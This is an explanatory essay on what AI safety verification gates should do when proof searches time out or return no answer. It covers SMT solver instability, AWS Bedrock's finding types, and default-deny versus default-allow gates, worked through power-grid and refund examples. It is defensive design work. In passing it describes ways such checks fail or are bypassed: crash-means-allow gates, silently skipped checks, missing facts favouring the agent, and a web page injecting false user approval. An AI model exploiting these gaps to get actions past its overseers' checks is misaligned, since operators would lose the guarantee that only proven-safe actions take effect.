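# What a safety gate should do when its proof search runs out of time

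## What is a verification gate, and why does its proof search sometimes not finish?

A verification gate is a program that sits between an AI system and whatever that system controls. When the AI system proposes an action, the gate looks for a proof that the action is safe enough, and if it finds one, the action takes effect. Proofs take time to find, and most actions have a deadline. Sooner or later, a deployed gate will reach a deadline without having proved the action either safe or unsafe, so its designers need to decide beforehand what happens then.

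Suppose an AI system helps run an electricity grid by proposing new output settings for every power station and battery in a region every five minutes. The *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), the founding document of a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), lists this kind of real-time power dispatch among its candidate applications. The AI system is the proposer, and the gate has to judge each setting before it goes out because a low-cost setting may overload a transmission line.

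### The three parts behind the gate

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) provides the general framework. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. For the grid, it would be the equations that calculate the flow on every line from the generators' outputs, together with ranges for quantities such as wind and demand. Some of the uncertainty comes from people, and nobody can model them in a way that is both accurate and understandable. The paper suggests listing a set of ways a person might behave, without assigning them probabilities, and requiring a proof that holds for every one.

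The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A simple one could be "No line exceeds its rating in the next half hour." ARIA's thesis gives a more ambitious example, which requires a probability below one in ten thousand that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing.

The verifier then tries to show that the action meets the specification within the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure is level 9, and a proof short enough for humans to read is level 10. They say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

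In principle, a developer could run the verifier once, before deployment, and prove that the proposer will never issue a bad setting. This would be very hard for a large neural network. In the May 2026 revision of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* thesis, Ammann concedes that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable". A gate has the smaller task of checking one proposed action, from the grid's present state, over a limited time horizon. Dalrymple and colleagues note that shorter horizons make verification easier. However, the verifier must run again for every action, with limited time for each.

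### Soundness, completeness and the two halves of a proof

A verifier is sound if it never approves an unsafe action, and complete if it eventually finds a proof for every safe one. Either property is easy to get alone, since a verifier that approves nothing is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Soundness matters more for a gate, because an unsound verifier can let an overload through, whereas an incomplete one leaves some safe settings without a proof.

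Soundness holds only relative to the world model and the specification. If the equations leave out a line, even a valid proof will not protect that line. Dalrymple and colleagues account for model error with a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in ten thousand, the bound for a day of 288 five-minute steps is about 97 percent.

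Finding a proof is a separate task from checking one, and the difference matters at a deadline because the search may never end. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) defines a checking program V that takes a rule R, a submitted program p and a candidate certificate c, and always halts with a yes or a no. The rule covers p if V(R, p, c) = 1 for some c. A search that tries c = 0, 1, 2 and so on ends only if such a certificate exists. Real provers use much better search methods, but their searches can also run forever when there is no certificate to find.

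Dalrymple and colleagues compare finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, and checking the proof to confirming that it is a needle. They point out that a few hundred lines of code can do the checking. Certificates are attractive for AI safety because a powerful but untrusted AI system can search for proofs, while a small checker that people trust rejects the bad ones.

Checking is usually quick, but nobody has shown that it always can be. Pérez-Acle notes that if every claim about what a program does within a time limit had a short certificate that could be checked quickly, every problem solvable in exponential time would be in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Whether all those problems are in NP is an open question.

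### Why the search may not end

No program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. This is the halting problem, and Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply the theorem to AI agents that write and run code. They show that no algorithmic guardrail can block a dangerous program and every program that behaves exactly as it does without also blocking other programs.

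An example from Pérez-Acle's paper applies to the grid with little change. Suppose the proposer submits a short control script instead of a list of settings. The script checks each even number in order, starting from 4, and trips the main breaker if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. No counterexample exists below 4 × 10^18, so the script will behave well in any test run, but proving it safe would prove the conjecture, which was still open when the paper appeared in November 2026.

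Even if Goldbach's conjecture were settled, there would still be safe programs that the verifier could not certify, because anyone can build one from the verifier itself. Such a program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the verifier certified this program, the program would find the certificate and perform the forbidden action, so the verifier would be unsound. A sound verifier therefore never certifies it, and the program searches forever without doing any harm. Pérez-Acle shows that for a verifier n bits long, such a program is only about n bits long too.

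This is probably less of a worry for a gate's designer than the theorems seem to suggest. In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found the obstruction to be "adversarial rather than typical". Also, a list of generator outputs with a half-hour horizon is not an open-ended program. Undecidability rules out a gate that always has an answer, but it does not explain most ordinary timeouts well, at least while the proposer has no means or motive to write programs like the one above.

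A proof search is more likely to run out of time because of the amount of computation it needs. If a program's running time is limited, its safety within that limit is decidable, because the verifier can run the program in a sandbox until the limit and observe what it does. But deciding can still be slow. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must spend essentially the whole limit on some program. That program runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted, so any early verdict about it is wrong. Franco and Gershenson similarly show that deciding the safety of an agent with bounded memory, values and running time is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, and every known general method for those problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

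The grid version of the problem does not depend on self-reference. Suppose a storm has cut communications with 40 breakers, each of which may now be open or closed, and the gate must show that a new setting overloads nothing in any combination. The verifier has five minutes to check 2^40 combinations, about 1.1 trillion. At a million per second, testing them all would take nearly thirteen days, and each additional breaker would double that time.

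Verifiers avoid such counts by approximating. An over-approximation covers everything that could happen and perhaps some things that could not. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to over-approximate where feasible, because an action that is safe across the larger set is also safe in the smaller, real one. This keeps the verifier sound but may make it incomplete, meaning that it can fail to prove some safe actions safe.

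Suppose a power line rated at 100 MW already carries 90 MW. A wind farm feeds it w, which can be anything from 0 to 30 MW, and under the proposed setting a battery beside the farm absorbs exactly what the farm produces. The flow is always 90 + w − w = 90 MW, so the setting is safe. But a verifier that tracks each quantity only as a range doesn't use the fact that the farm's output and the battery's intake are equal. It computes 90 plus something between 0 and 30, minus something between 0 and 30, and gets a flow between 60 and 120 MW. The upper end exceeds the rating, so the verifier can't prove the setting safe, and running the same calculation for longer won't change the result.

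The usual remedy is to cut the range into pieces. When the verifier treats wind of 0 to 10, 10 to 20 and 20 to 30 MW separately, the upper bound falls to 100 in each case and the proof succeeds. With six such farms and batteries on the line, however, the errors add up, and the verifier must cut each farm's range into 18 pieces to reach the same bound. If it cuts them evenly, it has to check 18^6 combinations, or about 34 million. Splitting therefore restores the precision the proof needs, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of farms.

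Automated provers remain usable despite all this because of heuristics, which are rules of thumb about where to look first. Suppose the proof depends only on whether one of the 40 breakers, the one on the tie line to the neighbouring region, is open or closed. If it is closed, the neighbour's spare capacity guarantees that nothing overloads, and if it is open, a different but equally simple argument applies. A solver that considers the tie line first finishes after two cases. One that leaves it until last works through 2^39 settings of the other breakers, about 550 billion, and has to split on the tie line in each one. The certificate is the same two-line argument in both runs, and a checker would accept it at once.

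This makes it difficult to set a budget, the time the verifier may spend on one decision. The running time depends on both the question and the luck of the search, and it is hard to know in advance which questions will take too long. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), an updated version of ARIA's original thesis, proposes using neural networks to guide algorithms for NP-complete problems, which it describes as practical only in combination with "good heuristics". Better guidance should make timeouts rarer, but it doesn't guarantee that the verifier will finish in time on the next action.

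### What ARIA asked for, and what a gate can do at its deadline

In the same thesis, Dalrymple, then the programme's director, suggested that the deployed system could carry a verifier "fast enough to run in real-time", as an alternative to certifying one neural network for every situation in advance. He thought this would be especially useful where checking every case beforehand would take exponential computation. He also allowed for a verifier that relies on estimated bounds on the probability of harm rather than full proofs.

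Dalrymple also wanted the system to keep a backup policy in reserve, which would take over whenever the verifier couldn't show that the main policy was safe. The backup would have stronger guarantees across a wider variety of situations but would perform less well. On the grid, it might run expensive local power stations and keep every line far below its rating.

Verification can fail in two ways. The verifier may find a wind speed at which the new setting overloads a line, which disproves the setting's safety, at least according to the model. Or the five minutes may run out, or the approximation may be too coarse, and the verifier proves nothing either way. In that case the setting may be excellent. In a footnote to the first version of the thesis, ARIA describes one such architecture, which switches to its backup controller if certification "ever fails or runs out of time". The system responds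 the same way to both kinds of failure, even though only a disproof is evidence against the action.

That is one of four things a gate can do if the action is still undecided at its deadline. It can allow the action, perhaps because the interrupted search produced a reassuring partial bound. It can also refuse the action, which leaves the system without a new instruction.

The gate can also wait, if the application permits. Pérez-Acle distinguishes gatekeepers that must eventually admit or reject a program from those that may keep it waiting indefinitely. A service that reviews software before release could be the second kind, but a gate for a grid could not wait long. Demand changes whether or not new settings arrive, so after a few minutes waiting amounts to choosing the old settings.

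The gate can instead substitute another action. ARIA's backup policy does this, and so does the controller in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026), which applies only steps that its verifier has accepted. When the verifier rejects a proposal outright, a separate component supplies a repair, which the controller verifies before applying. The safety proof for this scheme holds for any proposer, however bad, but it assumes that a verifiable repair always exists. If there is a deadline, the proof for the repair must also be ready in time, or the gate will have two undecided actions.

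## What does a timeout tell the gate?

A timeout means that one search did not finish within its time limit. The action may still be safe, and the same search with different options might have proved it safe in under a second.

Many verifiers use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. Z3, from Microsoft Research, and cvc5 are two widely used ones. To check a grid setting, the verifier uses the solver to search for a counterexample, which is a combination of wind, demand and breaker positions that overloads a line. If the solver shows that no such combination exists, the verdict is *proved safe*, at least under the world model. If it finds one, the verdict is *proved unsafe*. If it stops without doing either, the verdict is *undecided*.

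Over-approximation can produce an overload that isn't real, like the 120 MW flow in the earlier example of the wind farm and its battery. The gate should therefore replay any counterexample in the exact equations and record "proved unsafe" only if the line still overloads. Otherwise the setting is undecided.

Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2025), in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, give good evidence that a timeout need not reflect anything about the question. They studied 11 Z3 queries that behaved erratically. Three of these timed out at 60 seconds in every variant their testing tool produced, but each took less than a second after the team fixed bugs in Z3. The bugs had caused those timeouts, so the timeouts were not a sign of danger. For one of the three, the proof that Z3 should have found has about ten steps.

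A timeout can carry statistical information about whether a setting is safe. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 proposed settings are unsafe, and the verifier times out on 5 percent of the safe settings and half of the unsafe ones. Then 59 settings time out and 10 of those are unsafe, so the risk is 17 percent after a timeout, compared with 2 percent overall. But if the verifier times out on 5 percent of both kinds, a timeout doesn't change the risk. An operator could estimate these rates by finishing old searches offline, though the rates would shift whenever somebody changed the proposer or the solver. They would also only describe a population of actions, and the gate needs a proof about the specific action proposed.

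When a solver's methods can't settle a question however long it runs, it can give up early, but it can also run until it times out. Z3's developers recorded a benchmark that should have ended in "unknown" because one of the solver's methods was incomplete. Instead, the solver ran until its 20-second limit, re-checking a part of the problem whose result could never change. An engineer who saw only the timeout might have doubled the time limit, which wouldn't have helped.

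### Other ways to get no answer

A crash or a lost connection gives the gate no more information about the action than a timeout does, but each needs a different repair. Under default-deny, the gate blocks the action in every row below.

| What happened | What it should trigger, besides refusal |
|---|---|
| The search reached its limit | Switch to the fallback; log the query and the limit |
| The solver gave up early | Switch to the fallback at once; have an engineer change the encoding or the solver's options |
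| The verifier crashed | Restart it; keep the input that crashed it; raise an alarm if it happens again |
| The gate could not reach the verifier | Retry while time remains; alert the operator |
| The proposal was malformed | Return the reason to the proposer, which may try again |
| The world model or specification was unreadable | Stop approving actions until an engineer repairs it |
| The check never ran | Treat it as a fault in the gate; find out which earlier actions also went unchecked |

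Some systems for AI agents already separate failures in this way. *Soteria* (2026) monitors the tool calls of language-model agents. When it rejects a call, it tells the model why so that the model can retry. If a tool runs but its result violates the condition its developer promised, the system halts, because the developer's description of the tool must be wrong. If an approved call fails at runtime, for instance because of a network timeout, the agent's state doesn't change and it tries again. Retrying is sensible only if repeating the call is harmless, since a call that timed out may already have taken effect.

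The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) take the opposite approach to crashes. They check an agent's tool calls against policy rules and return only "allow" or "reject", so a crash has to count as one or the other. The designers chose "allow", with a note in the log, so that bugs in the gates wouldn't cause new false refusals. As a result, any input that crashes a gate also gets past it.

### Amazon Bedrock's seven findings

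Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) platform for language models, offers a commercial verifier that reports several kinds of non-answer separately. The verifier, called Automated Reasoning checks, compares a chatbot's answers with a policy, a set of logical rules extracted from documents such as an HR handbook. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, language models translate the question and answer into logic, and SMT solvers then check them against the rules.

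Suppose a rule grants parental leave to full-time employees with more than 12 months' service. A full-time employee with 18 months' service asks whether she qualifies, and the chatbot says yes. The translation yields two premises (full-time, 18 months) and one claim (eligible), and the solver confirms that the claim follows.

Each check returns one or more of seven findings. The advice below comes from AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, and the last column shows the corresponding safety gate verdict for each finding.

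| Finding | Meaning | AWS's advice | Gate verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| valid | The claims follow from the premises and rules | Serve the answer and log the finding | Proved safe |
| invalid | The claims contradict the rules | Rewrite the answer; block it if rewriting keeps failing | Proved unsafe |
| satisfiable | The claims hold under some conditions only | Add the missing conditions or ask the user | Proved unsafe |
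| impossible | The premises or the rules contradict each other | Ask the user to clarify; review the policy if that fails | Undecided |
| translationAmbiguous | The translating models disagreed | Ask the user which reading is right | Undecided |
| tooComplex | The input exceeded processing limits | Split the input, or send a message that the answer could not be verified | Undecided |
| noTranslations | The input did not map onto the policy's variables | Serve the answer without this check, or use other filters | Undecided |

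AWS describes a satisfiable answer as incomplete rather than wrong. A safety gate has to be stricter, because it needs the claim to hold in every case, and a satisfiable finding comes with a scenario in which the claim is false. The impossible finding matters because any conclusion follows logically from contradictory premises, so a verifier that doesn't check for contradictions could "prove" an action safe from two sensor readings that cannot both be right.

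The tooComplex finding is Bedrock's version of a timeout. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* defines it as input with too much information to process "within its latency limits", and gives the example of a long answer with hundreds of interconnected claims about employee benefits. The finding contains no translation, rules or scenarios, so the application can't identify from it which claim caused the problem.

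A noTranslations finding means the solver has proved just as little, yet the advice is far more permissive. That makes sense when someone asks an HR chatbot how to cook pasta, because the HR policy has no rules about pasta. But noTranslations also appears when the policy has no variable for a relevant fact. In AWS's example, a student wants to hand in homework late with a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for fake notes, the check may find the claim valid and leave the detail that the note is fake untranslated, so AWS recommends treating untranslated content as a warning sign.

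The sample code in the integration guide ranks findings by severity and returns the most severe. It ranks tooComplex as tied for most severe and noTranslations as least severe, below even valid. An answer with one proved claim and one untranslated claim therefore comes out as valid. That may be tolerable for a chatbot, but if a grid's proposer sends a command to a device that the world model omits, a gate with the same ranking could approve the whole package because the other commands passed.

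Bedrock's checks work only in "detect mode", so they return findings and never block anything. The customer's application has to do the enforcing, which makes it the gate. AWS suggests a rewriting loop in which the model revises a failed answer and resubmits it, usually for at most two to five rounds. When the rounds run out, one option AWS suggests is to return the best answer so far with a warning, which amounts to default-allow.

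An application can also skip the check by accident. In two of Bedrock's interfaces, Converse and InvokeModel, the developer has to tag the text that needs checking. If the tags are missing, the request succeeds without an error and the checks don't run. The only sign is that a usage counter, automatedReasoningPolicyUnits, reads 0, so AWS tells developers to confirm that it is above zero. A third interface, ApplyGuardrail, is safer because it returns an error if the request contains no claim to check.

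The sample ranking function returns an empty value when there are no findings. An application that blocks only "invalid" answers would let that empty value through. A gate should instead look for evidence that the check ran, covered the whole action and ended in a proof.

### When there is nothing to check

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) offers a principled way to sort some of these cases. In the system it describes, an AI agent works on a task, a separate gate inspects the resulting files, and the agent tries again until the gate passes the work or the attempts run out. The gate returns one of three verdicts. PASS means that the stated condition holds, REJECT means that it doesn't, and INCAPACITY means that the gate could not determine whether it holds.

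They define incapacity as only a malformed call to the gate, or a missing or unreadable file that the agent was never allowed to write. An empty or garbled file from the agent is part of the agent's work, so the gate must return an answer. If the gate cannot parse a file the agent wrote, the gate should report the error so the agent can try again. If the file holds the gate's own reference data, no retry can help and the run should stop. The bytes could be identical in both cases, so the response depends on a list, written before the run, of files the agent may not touch.

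The authors learned this from mistakes in their own checkers. Twenty-four had reported incapacity when given empty or malformed work, which ended runs that an error message might have kept going. This also made their error rate look perfect, because 84 of 233 deliberately altered test cases were counted as "not judged" and left out. A safety gate's accuracy figures could be distorted in the same way if its operator leaves out timeouts.

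A gate can give the wrong answer when it has nothing to check. For example, a check that every entry in a ledger balances will pass an empty ledger. The authors found 47 gates with flaws of this kind in their shipped code. The remedy is to require that the thing being checked exists. For a grid gate, this means rejecting a proposal that maps onto nothing in the world model and returning the reason to the proposer.

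However, *Bounded Loops* has no verdict for a timeout. Its proof that every run ends in exactly one of the three verdicts assumes that the gate always finishes. The system never cuts a gate short, because a partial check yields no verdict. A run may therefore exceed its declared time limit by the length of one gate check, which can double the total time in the paper's configuration. A grid with a five-minute deadline can't allow this, so its gate needs "undecided" as a separate verdict.

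### Clock time and counted work

A budget can limit either elapsed time or the solver's work. Z3 has a counter for work called rlimit. Bjorner's change *adding rlimit resource limit facility* introduced it as a "platform and architecture independent method for canceling activities". A time limit stops a search after less work on a slow or busy machine, whereas a work limit should stop it at the same point on every machine.

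Running time and rlimit can diverge a great deal. Lopes (2020), in *[analyzer][z3] Limit Z3 without timeouts*, pointed out that rlimit adds up operations from very different algorithms, so queries with the same count can take very different amounts of time. In *[analyzer][RFC] Taming Z3 query times*, a developer of Clang's static analyzer, a tool that looks for bugs in C and C++ programs, later measured both on more than 200 projects and reported no useful correlation. Some queries ran for over an hour while using hardly any of their rlimit allowance. He proposed limiting each query to both 300 milliseconds and 400,000 rlimit units.

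After the change, another user found that identical runs of the analyzer gave different bug reports. The differences remained when he switched off the time limits but kept the work limit, and disappeared only when he disabled all the new limits. The developer replied that the old 15-second timeout had also caused inconsistent results. No one in the thread established why runs still differed under the work limit alone, but the problem is a good reason to test a counter inside the deployed system before relying on it.

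Clock limits aren't exact either. cvc5's *Resource limits* explains that the solver checks its own limits and runs on to a safe stopping point before returning "unknown". If a subroutine runs for a long time without using resources, the solver detects only afterwards that its deadline has passed. An overall time limit kills the process, but works only when cvc5 runs as a standalone program.

A gate with a real deadline probably needs both kinds of limit. The work limit should be low enough to stop most hard searches before the timer does, so that the outcome rarely depends on how busy the machine was. A timer outside the verifier guarantees that the gate acts by its deadline. The log should record which limit ended the search. Darum, a tool for the verification language Dafny, already distinguishes "Out of Resources" from a timeout.

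### Why a second run may give a different answer

Even with a repeatable budget, small changes to a query can change the verdict. In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) took queries from several kinds of software, shuffled their assertions, which doesn't change their meaning, and gave each search 20 minutes. They called a query unstable if its running times varied by at least as much as their average or, where some versions timed out, if its success rate was clearly not close to zero or one. Among queries from bounded model checking, which looks for errors a program can reach within a limited number of steps, 29 percent of hard ones and 8 percent of randomly chosen ones were unstable on Z3.

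Harder queries also tended to be less stable, so instability will occur most often on queries that are likely to time out anyway. The measured success rate also depends on the time limit, because a query that always finishes within 20 minutes may only sometimes finish within five.

Cebeci and colleagues traced the causes in their 11 cases. Six came from solver bugs and two from unsuitable settings. In the other three, Z3 behaved as specified but not as its users expected. One nine-line query returned "unknown" exactly half the time, depending on which branch Z3 explored first. Another succeeded with every random seed, then failed with every seed after the team standardised the names of its variables and functions. The names affected the order of the search, so changing the seed could not reveal the problem.

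The team conjectures that fixable engineering faults cause most instability. Eleven hand-picked queries are weak evidence for that, but a later result is encouraging. In *A Deeper Look at Depth*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026) changed how Z3 counts the depth of its reasoning steps and tested 5,500 variants of 55 queries. The number that ended in "unknown" fell from 489 to 29, but timeouts fell only from 1,813 to 1,779. The change therefore mostly helps with searches that stop before the time limit.

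If the gate approved an action and stored the certificate, any auditor can check that certificate years later without repeating the search. An undecided verdict leaves no certificate to check. If an investigator reruns a timed-out query after a blackout and gets a proof in two seconds, that doesn't show that the gate malfunctioned, since a new solver version or a different order of lines in the query could explain the result.

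To make an undecided verdict reproducible, the gate has to store the exact query text, the solver's version and options, the random seed, and the amount of work done when the search stopped. AWS's suggested audit log includes the input, the findings, the policy version and the action taken, but no solver seed or resource count. Cebeci and colleagues want solvers to draw all their random choices from explicit seeds and to let engineers replay a recorded search, which would make undecided verdicts much easier to audit.

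### When the proof arrives late

Sometimes the verifier finishes a proof just after the gate has timed out. The proof is still valid, but it applies to an action taken from a particular state, and that state may have changed. In computer security, this problem is called time of check to time of use. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes it in AI agents that validate a file or web page and then act on a stale copy. One countermeasure in *Mind the Gap* (2025) is a prompt that rewrites a user's request so that the agent checks the current state immediately before acting. A gate can enforce the same check in code.

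To let the gate use late proofs, every statement the verifier proves must include a set of starting states and a latest starting time. The gate may then use a late proof only after confirming that the action is exactly the one proved, the current state is in the set, the latest starting time has not passed, the world model and specification are the same versions used in the proof, and no newer decision has replaced the action. If any condition fails, the proof has expired and the action needs a new one.

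On the grid, this could go as follows:

- **12:00:00.** The proposer submits setting A. The verifier looks for a proof that A is safe until 12:35 if it takes effect between 12:05 and 12:08, with demand of 900 to 950 MW, wind of 10 to 20 MW, and the breakers and generators as they are now.
- **12:05:00.** The deadline passes without a proof. The gate records "undecided" and keeps the old setting.
- **12:06:10.** The proof arrives. Demand is 930 MW, wind is 14 MW, and the breakers and generators have not changed. The gate applies A.

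If a breaker had tripped at 12:05:40, the gate would have had to discard the proof. It would also have had to discard the proof if it had arrived at 12:08:30, even with every reading unchanged, because the proof doesn't cover a start that late. The gate's refusal can itself invalidate a proof. If the gate had responded to the timeout by starting local power stations, the generators would no longer have matched the proof's assumptions.

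Applying A late also affects the next decision. By 12:06:10 the verifier may already be checking setting B, assuming the old setting is still in force. That search has to start again unless its assumptions cover both the old setting and A. A designer can make late proofs more useful by requiring them to cover wider ranges and a longer starting window, but the verifier then has more cases to check and is more likely to time out.

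## Why should no answer count as a refusal?

Gates usually refuse an undecided action, and the reasoning is older than AI agents. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT published eight design principles for protecting information in shared computers. One of them, which they credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, was fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Under this principle, which is called default-deny when applied to a gate, nobody gets access unless a rule grants it.

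Saltzer and Schroeder's argument was mostly about which mistakes people notice. Every large system contains cases that its designers didn't think through. A system that requires explicit permission refuses these cases, so somebody complains and an engineer fixes the mistake. If the system only lists what it forbids, they get through, and in normal use nobody has a reason to look for them.

AI agents make the second kind of mistake too. *Reason Less, Verify More* tested a small language model on simulated airline bookings, with tools that carried out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy didn't allow it. In 78 percent of the failures, the final database was wrong and no tool had reported an error.

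### Why the budget doesn't affect the guarantee

Let V(a, s, b) be the verifier's verdict on action a from state s with budget b. If the verifier is sound, V(a, s, b) is "proved safe" only when a is safe from s, relative to the world model and specification. A default-deny gate applies a only when V(a, s, b) is "proved safe", so with a sound verifier, every proposed action the gate applies is safe relative to the same model and specification.

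This proof works for any b. With a budget of zero, the gate refuses everything and the guarantee still holds. A longer budget only lets more safe actions through. An unstable solver may refuse a setting it approved yesterday, but this can't break the guarantee as long as its proofs are valid.

A default-allow gate applies action a unless V(a, s, b) returns "proved unsafe". To give the same guarantee, the verifier would have to prove every unsafe action unsafe within the budget. Soundness doesn't ensure that, and the earlier example of 40 breakers with unknown positions shows how easily a search can miss its deadline. At the first timeout, the gate applies an action that nobody has proved safe. The action may turn out fine, but the operator can no longer say that the system takes only actions proved safe.

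If an unproved setting causes damage, later proved settings may not repair it. Suppose an unproved setting overloads a line at 12:05. At 12:10 the verifier has to start from the overloaded grid, and there may be no setting left that it can prove safe.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof of this kind for a gate on AI agents' tool calls. It expresses the policy in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proves that the gate allows a call only if the call satisfies the policy's formal meaning. The guarantee also assumes that the gate receives accurate information about the system's state and that every call with consequences passes through the gate. On a customer-service benchmark, agents without the gate made at least 33 calls that changed records in ways the policy forbids, while agents with the gate made none.

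Sankar and colleagues' gate doesn't search for a proof at each call, because Lean checks the proofs once, when the developer builds the policy. Missing or malformed data is its equivalent of a timeout. Suppose a rule blocks refunds on orders flagged for fraud, and the fraud flag is missing. A carelessly written program would treat the order as not flagged and issue the refund. To prevent this, they add a separate condition, so the gate allows a call only if every relevant part of the policy evaluates without an error.

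### Who has to prove what

Under default-deny, whoever wants an action must show that it is safe, and the gate doesn't have to show that it is dangerous. But a designer can accidentally reverse this burden of proof through the question that the gate gives its solver.

Suppose a shop pays a refund only if the order is at most 30 days old and the shop has not already refunded it. An AI agent proposes an £80 refund on a 12-day-old order. The payments database is slow to respond, so the gate can't yet check whether the shop has already refunded the order.

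A proof gate, like the grid verifier described earlier, uses the solver to search for a counterexample:

age = 12 and (age > 30 or already refunded)

The solver finds a solution, in which the shop has already refunded the order, so the gate refuses.

A consistency gate looks for a way that the refund could obey the rule:

age = 12 and age ≤ 30 and not already refunded

The solver also finds a solution here, one with no earlier refund, so this gate allows the payment. Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, built a gate that admits calls this way.

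| What the database reports | Proof gate | Consistency gate |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier refund | Pays | Pays |
| An earlier refund | Refuses | Refuses |
| Nothing yet | Refuses | Pays |

The two gates use the same solver, policy and facts, and they disagree only when a fact is missing. The consistency gate assumes the missing fact favours the agent. Refusing on timeouts wouldn't fix this, because nothing timed out. When the proof gate refuses, the solver's solution identifies the missing fact, so the agent can wait for the database and try again.

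Access-control standards have the same problem. XACML 3.0, a language for access rules from the standards organisation OASIS, has an "Indeterminate" result for requests that the rules engine can't evaluate. The standard defines a default-deny enforcement point, called "deny-biased", which grants access only on an explicit "Permit", and a default-allow one, called "permit-biased", which refuses only on an explicit "Deny".

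However, a deny-biased enforcement point can still receive a "Permit" because data is missing. By default, XACML treats a missing attribute as an empty collection, and a match against an empty collection is false. A rule that denies refunds when the order's status is "refunded" therefore doesn't apply when the status is missing. If another rule permits refunds, the result can be "Permit". Policy writers can prevent this with the MustBePresent setting, which makes a missing attribute produce "Indeterminate".

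A newer OASIS draft, ACAL 1.0, requires enforcement points to deny access unless they receive an explicit "Permit". It also warns about web servers that allow any request that matches no rule. The same web address can be written in several ways, so a request for a protected page may match no rule because its address is written in an unusual way.

The burden of proof means little if the proposer can supply its own evidence. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a gate that takes facts only from the results of real tool calls and from the user's own messages. If a malicious web page persuades the agent to claim that the user has approved a transfer, the claim has no effect on the gate. The gate also ties each confirmation to one exact action and lets the agent use it only once. If a call's outcome is unknown, the gate still counts the call against any quota, so an agent can't retry a single-use payment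 when the first attempt returns no answer.

### When is refusal the cheaper mistake?

The soundness proof doesn't show that the guarantee is worth its cost. For that, a designer can compare expected losses. Suppose an action has timed out, and let

- q be the probability that it is unsafe,
- H be the harm if it is unsafe and goes ahead, and
- C be the cost of refusing it if it is safe.

Allowing the action has an expected loss of qH, and refusing it has an expected loss of (1 − q)C. The gate should refuse when

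qH > (1 − q)C.

Suppose 0.1 percent of proposed actions are unsafe, and the verifier times out on 40 percent of the unsafe actions and 2 percent of the safe ones. In a million proposals, the numbers are:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| Timed out | 19,980 | 400 |

So q is 400 out of 20,380, or about 2 percent, and the other 98 percent of the refusals are false. Refusal has the lower expected loss if H is more than about 50 times C.

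On the grid, a false refusal might cost £2,000, because expensive power stations run for another five minutes. The gate should then refuse if an unsafe setting would do more than about £100,000 of damage, which a city-wide blackout easily would.

The shop gets the opposite result. If an employee can check a refused refund for £5, and a wrongly paid refund loses £80, H is only 16 times C. With the same q, the shop should pay a refund when the proof search times out. But this holds only while q stays low, and allowing actions by default rewards a proposer for submitting ones that the verifier cannot decide. At a q of 6 percent, refusal would already be slightly cheaper.

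An operator would also struggle to show that q is low enough when H is large. If H is 1,000 times C, default-allow makes sense only when q is below about 0.1 percent. To be 95 percent confident of that, the operator would need to finish about 3,000 timed-out searches offline and find no unsafe action among them. A grid gate that makes 288 decisions a day and times out on 2 percent of them would take about 17 months to collect that many, and the proposer and solver would have to stay the same throughout.

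So far the calculation has treated refusal as harmless apart from its cost. But a refused action leaves the system doing something else, such as running the grid on old settings while demand rises. Let f be the probability that this fallback causes the same harm H. The gate should then refuse when

qH > (1 − q)C + fH.

With q at about 2 percent, a fallback risk of 0.5 percent raises the threshold from 50 times C to 67 times C, and a risk of 1.5 percent raises it to about 212 times C. If f is as large as q, refusal is never the better choice, however large H is, because the same harm is just as likely after a refusal. To justify default-deny, a designer therefore has to show both that an accident would be terrible and that the fallback is less likely to cause one.

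The soundness proof has the same gap because it covers only the proposed actions that the gate applies. The whole system is provably safe only if someone has also proved the fallback safe.

### When refusal does the harm

Saltzer and Schroeder described their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. They also counted preventing an authorised user from using information as one of three kinds of security violation. In some systems that is the most dangerous kind, which makes the case for default-allow strong there.

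Suppose an AI system monitors hospital patients, and a gate is meant to filter out false alarms before they reach a nurse. An "unsafe" action is then a false alarm, so H is the harm of a wasted trip to the bedside. C is the harm of suppressing a real alarm, which could be a death. Even if 90 percent of undecided alarms are false, the gate should let them through if a missed emergency is more than nine times as bad as a wasted trip.

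The designer can get the same behaviour from default-deny by changing which action needs the proof. If the gate judges proposals to silence an alarm, it refuses any proposal it can't decide, and the alarm sounds. This version is better because it guarantees that the system silences an alarm only after proving that it is false. I suspect that in many apparent exceptions to default-deny, the designer has put the gate on the wrong action.

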